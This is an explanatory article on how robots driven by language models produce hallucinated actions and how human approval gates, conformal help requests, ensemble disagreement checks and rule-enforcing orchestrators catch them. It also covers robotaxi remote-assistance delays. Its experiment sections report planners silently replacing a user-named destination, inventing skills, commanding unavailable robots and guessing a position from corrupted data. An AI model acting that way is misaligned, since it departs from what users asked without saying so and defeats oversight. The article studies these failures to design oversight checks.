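# Human approval and cross-checking by several models as defences against hallucinated robot actions

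## What is a hallucinated action, and where can it be stopped?

A hallucinated action is a robot action, proposed by a language model or similar learned system, that does not fit the scene in front of the robot. It may involve an object that is not there or a movement that the robot cannot validly make. The term comes from work on chatbots, where it refers to fluent but false text; in a robot, the same kind of mistake leads to physical movement. Two defences can act before the motors start: a person approves the proposed action, or other models (or further samples from the same model) check it.

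*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that tells two robot arms in which order to take apart an electric-vehicle battery for recycling. A camera and an object detector produce a text list of the parts on the bench and their coordinates. The operator types a request in plain language, and a language model writes a plan listing the parts to remove in order. The model can include a screw at a position where the detector found none, and an arm following that plan would reach for empty space or for whatever happened to be there. The system therefore drops any part whose name and coordinates do not appear word for word in the detector's list. The arms move only after the operator has read the remaining plan and pressed "Go".

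Planners invent objects mostly when the request does not match the scene. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models from 2024 and 2025 on deliberate mismatches of this kind. In one of its two simulated environments, about 1% of the objects that GPT-4o mentioned under ordinary requests were absent from the scene. That share rose to 37% when the researchers swapped in a scene with none of the objects the task needed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same change raised the share from 0% to 6%. These results identify a trigger for invented objects, but they do not predict how often a robot at work would go wrong, because the models are now old and the scenes were built to mislead.

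When told to turn on a washing machine that was not in the scene, a model in that study turned on the shower instead. This failure is harder to catch than a missing screw because the shower exists, so the action would pass a check against the list of detected objects.

### A test for validity

*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) precisely defines the physical side of the problem. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot motion commands. Soh and Lim imagine a perfect function f that takes the true state of the world s and a proposed action a. It returns 1 if carrying out a from s respects every physical and environmental constraint, and 0 if it does not. An action that would move the arm through the table or a joint past its limit gets a 0. If the action is a sequence of commands, it gets a 1 only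 if the constraints hold at every moment.

An action is hallucinated when the judge returns 0. Most VLAs of the kind they study start from random noise, so the same image and instruction can produce a valid action on one occasion and an invalid one on the next. The useful quantity is therefore a probability:

H(s, c) = Pr[ f(s, π(c, Z)) = 0 ]

Here c is the model's input (images, instruction, history), Z is the random noise, and π(c, Z) is the action the model outputs. H is the probability that a sampled action fails the test.

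Every action in a plan must pass, and the last one must leave the world in a state that counts as the goal. Otherwise the plan is hallucinated. If the goal is to wash laundry, turning on the shower is physically possible but still makes a hallucinated plan, because no laundry gets washed. Longer plans are also more likely to fail. If each step has at most a 99% chance of making progress, a 100-step plan succeeds at most about 37% of the time.

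Reaching towards a screw that is not there counts as a hallucinated action because nothing in the scene matches what the action refers to, even though the movement may break no physical constraint. Roboticists call this match grounding. They also use the word for the match between an action and what the robot is able to do.

The perfect judge exists only as a definition. Real systems approximate it with detections, simulators, other models or people.

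### Why a generator produces invalid motions

In Soh and Lim's example, a robot has to get round a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can go left or right, and the training data contain both routes. The model turns noise into movement smoothly, meaning that a small change in the noise makes a small change in the movement. Some noise values produce the left route and others the right. As the noise changes gradually from a left value to a right one, the movement also changes gradually, so at some point it must head into the island. The noise values that send the robot into the island form a region with a probability above zero, which Soh and Lim call the seam. The result holds even for a model that knows the state of the world perfectly.

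The size of the seam depends on the ratio W/L, where W is half the width of the gap between the two valid options and L is the most that the movement can change per unit of noise. For a generator that splits its valid samples evenly between two options, with W/L at 0.1 throughout, the paper's lower bound is about 8% invalid samples. More training data does not remove the bound. A less smooth generator would have a smaller seam, but smoothness also makes training more stable. Alternatively, the generator can always go left, or the system can make a discrete choice first ("left") and leave only the motion to the generator, in which case it relies on whichever layer makes that choice to choose correctly.

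Tasks that involve contact add a separate difficulty, even when there is only one way to do them. Soh and Lim model a mug grasp with seven numbers, and valid grasps vary in only two directions, the angle around the mug and the height. The other five dimensions must all be within tolerance at once. Halving the tolerance shrinks the valid region by a factor of about 32, so the generator has to pack its samples 32 times as densely to keep the same success rate. Generators that refine a motion over many small steps handle this better, which may be part of why they are popular for contact work.

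### From instruction to motor

Few systems turn a sentence directly into motor currents. According to *UniFS* (2026), a large VLA controlling a robot alone makes 1 to 10 decisions per second, too slow for steady control when things around the robot move. Many designs therefore stack several layers. In an example from *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a planner decides to open a drawer, a VLA reaches for the handle, and a solver works out the joint angles for the pulling motion. Between the planner and the motors there is usually an action chunk, a short run of motion commands that the model produces in one call and the robot executes in order.

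| Layer | What it produces | Typical pace | Checks that fit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Ordered steps or skills | Once per task, or every few seconds | Comparison with detected objects, a second model, a person's approval |
| Scene reasoning | A subgoal, a waypoint or an internal signal | 2 to 10 times a second | Fast model checks, tests of the target position |
| Motion policy | Action chunks | 30 to 200 commands a second | Reach and collision tests, a small verifier |
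| Motor controller | Corrections to joints and balance | Up to 1,000 times a second | Fixed limits on speed, force and position |

Speeds vary considerably between robots. Figure AI's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, pairs a vision-language model running at 7 to 9 cycles per second with a motion policy running at 200. The company's later system, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a layer for balance and contact that runs at 1,000 cycles per second. Planning is slower, by an amount that depends on the design. Erdogan and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds on average for one call to their planner, and 33 seconds for six samples with checking. For a planner that outputs waypoints, *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports a cut from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds on a real robot.

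At the far end, general-purpose models control a robot directly. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, had GPT-6 Astra steer a simulated robot through ten tasks. The average task took 32.5 minutes and about 17 decisions, or just under two minutes per decision, including execution. Across the whole benchmark, the model scored 99% on following instructions but only 46% on general manipulation, so understanding the request is no longer the main obstacle for such a model.

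Where a check sits determines what it can catch. A speed limit in the motor controller won't stop an arm from reaching slowly for the wrong part. A filter on part names can catch that error but misses physical problems. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that their text-only checks cannot detect whether an arm can reach the part or will collide with something on the way.

A single approval of a chunk covers a whole run of movements. Longer chunks mean fewer decisions to check, but Soh and Lim point out that each one is harder to get right and that the robot executes the later commands based on an older view of the scene. A common compromise is to predict a long chunk, execute the first part and then plan again.

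### Approval, monitoring and takeover

Human approval means that a person decides on a proposed action before the robot starts it, as with the "Go" button in the battery system. The same system also lets the operator interrupt a running sequence and type a new request, which is monitoring rather than approval. If the person does nothing, a robot that needs approval does not start the action, whereas a monitored robot carries on.

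In a takeover, the person takes control from the machine partway through a task. In remote driving, the person steers from the start, so there is no proposal to approve. Evidence about one of these arrangements does not automatically apply to the others, because stopping a moving arm and finding the wrong line in a list require different skills and allow different amounts of time.

Seven volunteers without robot experience used the battery system, and all 14 of the removal plans they approved matched what they had asked for. This direct trial of approval shows that novices can use the approval button, but it gives no evidence on whether they would have noticed a bad plan, because they never saw one.

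### What can go wrong with a check

Any real check only approximates the perfect judge, so it will sometimes make mistakes. It may let a bad action through (a false acceptance), which can cause damage, or block a good one (a false rejection), which wastes time. If false rejections happen often enough, people start looking for ways round the check.

Huang and colleagues faced the trade-off between strict and lenient checking. Their software tests whether the robot's joints can reach the position the model specifies, and sends the model the reasons for any refusal. With the strict version, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten tasks. A lenient version carried out an approximate motion and left the model to correct it afterwards. With that version the model completed all ten tasks, but the average number of decisions per task rose from 17 to 47. With one run per task, the extra success could be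 luck, and even if it isn't, one more completed task is a small gain for so many more decisions.

When every candidate fails the check, the system can abstain by carrying out none of them. In Soh and Lim's analysis, a planner proposes candidates up to a fixed number of times and outputs nothing if the verifier (the model or program that accepts or rejects them) accepts none. The probabilities of a valid output, a hallucinated output and an abstention then add up to one. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a system is useful, since a system that always abstains has a rate of zero. Allowing more attempts makes abstention rarer, but each attempt is another opportunity for the verifier to accept a bad candidate.

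Safe hold is what a robot does while it has no approved action, either stopping or switching to a low-risk behaviour. An arm on a bench can usually stand still, but a drone in the air has to hover or land. How long a robot can wait depends on the task.

### Informing the planner and blocking the action

Engineers often try to prevent hallucinated actions by giving the planner more information about which skills each robot has, which places exist and which rules apply. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by separately varying the information the planner had and what the system could refuse.

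In their main experiment, run in simulation, a drone searched for a victim and a wheeled rover then drove to the position the drone reported. The planner was GPT-5.4-mini in every condition. Of the 20 scenarios, 12 were normal and 8 contained a planted fault: a robot marked as unavailable (four scenarios), a destination outside the permitted area (two), or a failure in the drone's detection (two). In the enforced condition, a fixed program called the Robot Orchestrator stood between the planner and the robots. Before each step, it checked that the robot had the required skill, that the step's details were valid and matched the user's request, that the step was next in the agreed order, and that the robot's current state allowed it. It also checked values that became known only during the mission, such as the victim's position.

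| Condition | Steps that named a real, usable skill | Faulty steps sent to a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 51% | 53% |
| Registry of skills added | 96% | 23% |
| Registry and workflow rules in the prompt | 96% | 23% |
| Same prompt, with the Robot Orchestrator enforcing the rules | 96% | 0% |

The registry nearly eliminated invented skills and more than halved the share of faulty steps that reached a robot, but adding the workflow rules to the prompt brought no further drop. With all the rules in the prompt and nothing to enforce them, the system sent out the violating step in all eight fault scenarios, and a robot moved in six. Robots marked unavailable still received commands, and a rover with an out-of-bounds destination kept driving towards it until the mission's 300-second limit. Nothing moved in the other two scenarios only because the navigation software happened to reject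 the malformed coordinates.

The detection faults show that no prompt could have been enough, because the victim's position is not yet known when the planner writes its plan. When the drone's report arrived corrupted, a planner running without enforcement pieced together a plausible position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. The orchestrator checked for a valid position before dispatching the rover, found none and refused, so the rover stayed at its starting point.

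In a second test, using software stand-ins for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues generated one plan per scenario and ran it with and without enforcement. The system sent out 9 faulty steps out of 35 without enforcement and none with it. Because the plans were identical, the planner cannot explain the difference. The team made only two runs on real hardware.

The zeros also need some caution, because the drone experiment had so few steps that its 95% interval runs up to 8%, and the planted faults were all of kinds that the orchestrator's rules cover. The orchestrator cannot stop a grasp from slipping during an approved skill.

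Better information also changed the kind of mistake the planner made. When asked to carry a red cube to a "rooftop helipad", which was not a known location, the planner without a registry invented a skill that no robot had. The planner with the full registry and rules silently replaced the helipad with a real location, the drop-off point. A check that only tests whether skills and places exist would accept that step, just as it would accept the shower in place of the washing machine. The orchestrator rejected the step because one of its rules forbids replacing a destination the user has named.

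## How does a robot decide which actions need a person's approval?

The battery-dismantling system requires its operator to approve every plan. This is practical because the planner produces one short list per request and the arms can wait while the operator reads it. No operator could review every action chunk from a motion policy that produces several a second, so a robot with such a policy needs a rule for choosing the few decisions to send to a person. Researchers have mainly tried four rules, sometimes in combination.

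| Rule | The robot asks when | A mistake that gets past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | It has a plan ready | One that a tired operator clicks through |
| Approve critical actions | The action is irreversible, forceful or close to people | Gently fetching the wrong object |
| Ask when uncertain | The model gives serious weight to more than one option | A wrong action that the model is confident about |
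| Ask on disagreement | Members of an ensemble propose different actions | A wrong action that all members propose |

### Approving everything

Requiring approval for every plan works even when the robot gives no sign that anything is wrong. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes a system in which language models discuss a plan for a team of robots and a person must approve it before any robot starts. In another system, the robots work on their own until one of them hits a problem and posts a request for help, which any person or robot can answer.

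Asking for approval too often can lead a person to click "approve" by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of designs for AI agents, calls this habit "approval fatigue". A needless request therefore takes up the person's time and also makes a careless answer to the next request more likely.

### Approving critical actions

A robot can ask for approval less often if its designers decide in advance which actions are serious. A catalogue sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones. Everything else goes to a person, so the robot asks for approval before taking an action that nobody classified.

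*Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for AI agents that work with websites and files, uses a language model to decide which actions need approval. The model's instructions require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as a purchase, but not for harmless steps such as an ordinary web search. The model must ask in doubtful cases. For a robot, the actions that need approval might include pouring, cutting, letting go of a held object and moving quickly near people.

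*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes such a rule for robots. The gate rejects commands whose danger no precaution can remove, such as throwing a knife at someone. It holds a command back and asks a clarifying question if a critical fact is missing, or if a language model flags a possible critical hazard with low confidence. Otherwise the command goes ahead under a set of safety conditions. The gate is ordinary code and always gives the same answer for the same input, but it cannot react to a hazard the language model missed. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends keeping such a gate separate from the planner, so that the system that proposes a plan doesn't also approve it.

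The timing of the check also matters. A table may be clear when a robot sets off with a cup, but someone's hand may be in the way by the time the gripper opens. *LEASH* (2026) therefore includes a "commit gate", where a model rather than a person checks operations such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen. With the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna, each call to one of the system's gates took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more calls, adding over three minutes of waiting.

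*Assistron* (2026) bases this decision on the phase of the movement. The robot reaches towards an object by itself, then passes control to a person with a joystick for the grasp or release. The person takes over rather than approving an action, but the detector that triggers this switch could also trigger a request for approval when reaching turns into contact.

A criticality rule estimates how bad a mistake would be, not how likely it is. Turning on the shower instead of the washing machine is easy to undo and usually harmless, so the robot would do it without asking. The rule also relies on the planner's description of the action. If the planner mistakes a full cup of hot coffee for an empty one, "pick up the cup" looks low-risk.

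### Asking when the planner is uncertain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that makes a robot ask a person for help when its planner cannot settle on one option. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps. The software labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is right and reads the probability the model gives each letter. Ren and colleagues used letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes it a poor guide to whether the step is right.

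Language models are often overconfident, so a probability of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. KnowNo deals with this through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of solved examples. People mark the correct option in each of these calibration scenarios, and the software computes a score for each one:

score = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct option)

A high score means that the model gave the correct option little credit. With N scenarios and an acceptable error rate ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

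k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new scene, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose there are 19 calibration scenarios and the error target is 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the software keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.28. If the model then gives four options confidences of 0.55, 0.31, 0.09 and 0.05, the software keeps the first two. The robot shows both to the person and asks which one to carry out, even though the model's confidence in the first is much higher.

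The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the scenes by score. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 19 calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It lands in the first 18 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the correct option is among those the software keeps. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are badly wrong.

### Confident mistakes

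Suppose instead that the model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to the correct one. Only the wrong option passes the threshold, so the robot acts without asking. KnowNo cannot detect a confident mistake like this and can only limit how often such mistakes lead to a wrong action.

The limit comes from the calibration scenarios. If one of the 19 contains a confident mistake with a score of 0.98, the 18th smallest score does not change, but if two do, it rises to 0.98. The software then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.02, which in the example above would be all four. A planner that is often confidently wrong therefore makes the robot ask far more often.

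Ren and colleagues observed this when they replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B. The share of correct plans stayed above the 85% target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of scenarios, up from 67%.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, so one calibrated in a kitchen may not hold in a workshop. The error rate is an average over all scenarios, so a robot can meet a 90% success target while failing much more often on one rare kind of request. An unlucky set of calibration scenarios can also give a misleading threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold, which keeps the error rate within the target for 99% of possible calibration sets.

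The person must also pick the correct option, or stop the robot if it is missing. The next section covers how often people answer wrongly or too late. Finally, the text description of the scene must be accurate and the robot must be able to carry out the step. Ren and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. It matters a great deal for hallucinated actions because, if an object detector reports a screw that is not there, a planner can be confident about removing it and the person may see no question.

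A guarantee for each step would not be enough for a task with several steps, because the risk of failure grows with the length of the plan. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each one by the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct option. The resulting threshold makes the error target apply to the whole task.

### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in simulation, with an arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. They deliberately made the requests ambiguous, for example by asking for "a few blocks" or for a block to be put "next to" a bowl without saying on which side. Across 200 trials for each type of ambiguity, KnowNo stayed closest overall to its 85% target. Simply asking the model whether it was certain gave the user no way to set an error rate.

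They then ran two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, though the planner had information about only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them away or threw them out. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a fixed level. The researchers tuned that level so that both methods would produce equally good plans.

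| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Human help nearly doubled the share of completed tasks in the sorting test, but it took a lot of effort, since KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials. Ambiguous requests make the robot ask more often, so it would presumably ask less with clearer instructions. KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out every step, which wasn't always true in the kitchen test. The plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

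Labelling 400 examples for calibration took about four hours for tasks with several steps and an hour and a half for the others. Some newer systems skip calibration. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), for instance, a robot treats its target as uncertain if more than one object passes a probability threshold that the designers choose by hand. This is simpler, but the threshold does not correspond to a known error rate.

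Other designs try to distinguish between reasons for doubt. A robot can ask which of two bowls the user means, but asking which washing machine to use won't help if there isn't one. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a system that scores each request separately for ambiguity, hallucination and semantic conflict, then executes it, asks for clarification or rejects it. If the system rejects a request, it tells the user why. Separate scoring could catch some confident hallucinations, provided the hallucination score does not rest on the same mistaken view of the scene.

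*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that a robot which cannot recognise its own failure cannot ask for help with it. It proposes a button that lets the user start the replanning instead. The user then has to watch the robot, which having the robot ask for help was partly meant to avoid.

### Help requests from a motion model

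KnowNo needs a short list of options that a person can read, but a VLA produces motion commands. A VLA's mistakes also often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from the object. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) looked for warning signs inside one VLA, π0-FAST. This model writes each action chunk as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text, and assigns a probability to every token it could choose.

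INSIGHT takes four measurements per token from these outputs. Two are how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens (entropy) and how unlikely the chosen token was. The other two estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and how much from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small neural network with about 300,000 parameters uses the whole sequence of measurements to determine whether the robot should execute the chunk or ask for help.

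Karli and colleagues trained the network in two ways, using either labels for each step or labels for whole attempts. For the step labels, an expert went through the recordings and marked every step where the proposed action did not help complete the task. The attempt labels took less work to produce and recorded only whether the attempt succeeded. The researchers also tested conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty value for each step, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

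The recordings came from a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They cover 160 attempts in familiar arrangements and 469 with new positions or unfamiliar objects. The table uses the expert's step labels as the standard.

| Method | Needed requests made, familiar scenes | Requests that were needed, familiar scenes | Needed requests made, changed scenes | Requests that were needed, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
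| Network with step labels | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
| Network with success labels only | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

In familiar scenes, the conformal threshold missed fewer than 20% of the steps that needed help, as guaranteed, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary and its overall accuracy was 48%. The guarantee limits only missed requests. A single value per step did not separate good steps from bad ones well enough to keep both missed and unnecessary requests low. The network did better because it could use the pattern across the whole sequence.

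In changed scenes, however, even the network with detailed labels missed more than half of the steps that needed help, and a robot is most likely to need help in unfamiliar scenes. With recordings from the changed scenes added to the training data, the share of needed requests that the network made rose back to 70% on a mixed test set.

The labels also affected when and how often requests came. In failed attempts, the network with step labels made its first request at about the sixth step on average and made requests at 47% of all steps. The network with success labels made its first request at about the eighth step and made requests at 11% of steps. In successful attempts, it averaged 0.12 requests per attempt, compared with 0.71 for the network with step labels. Karli and colleagues compared the requests with labels and did not have people answer them, so the study does not show how many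 failures a person could have prevented.

INSIGHT depends on token probabilities. Many VLAs have none because, like the models in Soh and Lim's analysis, they generate a whole movement from random noise. One option for these VLAs is to compare several proposed movements.

### Asking when ensemble members disagree

Researchers used disagreement between models as a reason to ask for help before language-model planners existed. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, studied a learner that copies an expert's control of a machine. At each moment, the system decides whether the learner can act safely or the expert should act instead. The learner consists of several neural networks (ten in the pendulum experiment), all trained on the expert's examples. The networks tend to propose similar actions in familiar situations, but their proposals diverge in unfamiliar ones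 because each network extrapolates differently.

The learner may act only if this spread is below a set limit and its average proposal is within a set distance of the expert's action. A robot working alone has no expert action for comparison, so later systems that decide when to ask a person rely on the spread. Menda and colleagues tested the approach on a pendulum and a running robot, both simulated. At the same level of safety, limiting the spread alone produced a better learner than limiting the distance from the expert alone.

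They also assumed that the expert has essentially one way of acting in each situation. This assumption fails at the kitchen island from the previous section. If half the ensemble goes left and half goes right, the disagreement is large even though both routes are fine, so the robot asks a needless question.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, addressed the opposite problem, in which a situation is familiar but leaves little room for error. Their examples include moving a fork close to someone's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours. The ensemble may agree closely there because it has seen many examples, yet a small error still causes a failure. Hoque and colleagues therefore added an estimate of risk:

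Risk = 1 − Q

Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will reach its goal from where it is, with later success counting for less. The robot hands control to a person if the ensemble's disagreement or the risk is too high. It takes control back only after its proposals are close to the person's actions and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit. Without the stricter limit, control could pass back and forth every few moments.

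The supervisor sets a budget for requests. With a budget of 5%, each limit is the value that only 5% of the robot's earlier situations exceeded. KnowNo works the other way round: the user chooses an error rate and accepts however many requests it takes. A budget protects the supervisor's time, but the robot may then act alone in a situation where it needed help. Hoque and colleagues also calculate the burden on the supervisor:

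burden = number of handovers × (delay per handover + actions per handover)

If switching attention takes long, many short requests are a heavy burden even when each needs only one correction. In a study of this approach, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better on the concentration task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the approach's results depend on the accuracy of its novelty and risk estimates.

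*RESETTLE* (2026) measures disagreement among the actions a newer robot policy proposes, and starts an automatic recovery when they differ too much at two decisions in a row. Across six kinds of change to simulated scenes, such as different lighting, camera positions or wording, this trigger fired in 78% to 100% of failed runs and in 9% to 43% of successful ones.

A false alarm matters little when the response is automatic, but the same trigger could keep a person busy if it alerted them each time. Suppose 10 out of 100 runs fail. At the favourable end of both ranges, the person would get alarms in all 10 failed runs and about 8 successful ones. At the unfavourable end, the trigger would miss 2 failures and interrupt the person in about 39 runs that would have succeeded anyway.

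Using disagreement between a language model's samples to decide when to ask a person has a similar weakness to relying on high confidence. Ren and colleagues asked their planner each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and measured confidence by each option's share of the votes. In some scenarios the correct option got no votes, so lowering the threshold could not include it. The method also took 20 times as long.

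*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a measure of progress instead of disagreement. A separate general-purpose model estimates the robot's progress on its task, and the robot asks a person to take over if the estimates suggest it is likely to fail. Because the estimates do not come from the robot's own policy, the trigger does not need recalibrating each time the policy changes. In simulation, the method gave the most improvement per unit of human effort over three rounds of training. It could also detect a policy that is confident but making no progress, though only after the robot has started to move, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

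### Acting, asking or retraining

Asking a person helps only if the answer solves the problem. If a robot cannot fit a block into a hole, telling it which hole to use will not help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use conformal prediction to separate unclear requests from tasks that the robot cannot yet do, a method they call Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering.

The robot's motion policy proposes ten movements. A world model (a learned simulator) predicts what the cameras would show after each one, and a vision-language model describes each predicted result. The software merges results with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above". A vision-language model then gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones.

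If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a question in plain language, adds the answer to the instruction and checks again. If only "none of the above" remains, a person guides the arm through the task, and the system uses the correction to train an addition to the motion policy. The threshold must then be recalibrated, because the policy now generates different movements.

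The model can also be overconfident. Suppose the user asks the robot to put the block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. A model that only chooses among these movements will tend to pick the right-hand hole with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the user might mean, including that the user is left-handed, and then judge the options under each possibility. This moves some probability to "none of the above" and gives the robot a reason to ask the user.

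In a test of the method, a real arm placed a cup in one of two bins, following 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. In 40% of the ambiguous trials, a similar system without calibration chose a movement that failed. With calibration and questions, that share fell to 10%, and the success rate rose from 50% to 65%. After retraining, the success rate reached 80%, but the share of failed movements also rose to 20%, a difference of only two trials out of 20.

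Yuan and colleagues also measured how much human intervention each method needed, as a share of the steps in an attempt.

| Task | Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering | Person decides when to step in | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a bin (real arm) | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block in a hole (real arm) | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut on a peg (simulation) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The ensemble asked most often in all three tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to movements that differ but all work, as in the kitchen-island example. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they count a question in words as a single step, however long the person takes to read and answer it. The method also depends on correct predictions from the world model and accurate descriptions. If the world model wrongly shows a block sliding into a hole, the system can be confident about a movement that fails.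 Success in the two insertion tasks fell slightly short of the 85% target, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of simulating precise contact.

### Learning when help is useful

Even a request about a real problem can waste time if the person cannot improve the situation. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take this into account. The robot explores unfamiliar places on its own, and a remote operator can place a waypoint on its map when it gets stuck or keeps going over the same ground.

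The system learned from 134 simulated missions in which operators sometimes stepped in. It uses recent information about the robot's movement, the area explored, nearby obstacles and earlier requests to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after help. A third output determines whether the robot asks for help. Training rewards the system for exploring new ground and for requests that lead to progress, and penalises requests that turn out to be unnecessary.

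To test whether help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation, once with an intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. This comparison is more informative than counting only the progress after a request, because some of that progress would have happened without help.

Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking the labels it gave to objects it detected. Each person completed three ten-minute missions in random order, one without alerts, one with fixed rules and one with the learned system. The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area for 10 seconds.

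| Average per mission | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system asked less often, and its requests led to progress more often. Recovery was about three seconds faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did not trust the robot more or rate the alerts as more useful. Most were novices, and the study covered only one task in one environment.

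The study covers robots that get stuck rather than robots that act on a hallucination. The system's reward depends on the area explored, so it has no incentive to ask a person before a step that makes good progress but causes damage. Its designers would still need to list critical actions or places to stop such a robot from confidently driving through a flower bed.

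## How reliable and how fast are the people who are asked?

Every rule for deciding when to ask relies on a person who answers correctly and soon enough. KnowNo's guarantee, for example, holds only if the person always picks the right option. Robotaxi companies employ staff to answer questions from driverless cars, which the industry calls remote assistance. Its daily use provides some evidence of how people perform when a machine asks them something, but little evidence of how well they spot a hallucinated action, since the cars in the cases below had stopped to ask about a real scene.

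In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their staff assist self-driving vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the driverless-truck company's staff can only offer information and advice. Two other companies use something closer to human approval. According to May Mobility's letter, staff can approve a driving choice proposed by the car when that choice may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. In an example from Motional's letter, a car that meets unusual traffic controls stops and sends a proposed plan, and a person approves it or suggests another path. Waymo's cars also ask staff about single facts, such as whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus, and then work out what to do.

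### Where the time goes

The time between a robot's question and the arrival of the answer has five parts:

T = u + w + s + c + d

Here u is the time the question and images take to reach the operator, w is the wait for a free operator, s is the time the operator needs to understand the scene, c is the time to choose and enter an answer, and d is the time the answer takes to reach the robot. The robot then needs a moment to compare the answer with its sensor readings.

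Companies mostly publish the two network delays, u and d. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter. If it took ten seconds, two trips at 250 milliseconds would account for 5% of that, and the rest would be waiting, looking and deciding.

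Senator Edward J. Markey's staff collected delay figures from the other companies and published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A dash in the table marks a figure they did not publish.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | – |
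| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

The companies reported these numbers themselves, and both worst cases come from correspondence with Senator Markey's staff. His office sees the spread as a safety risk and cites 2019 research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote advice.

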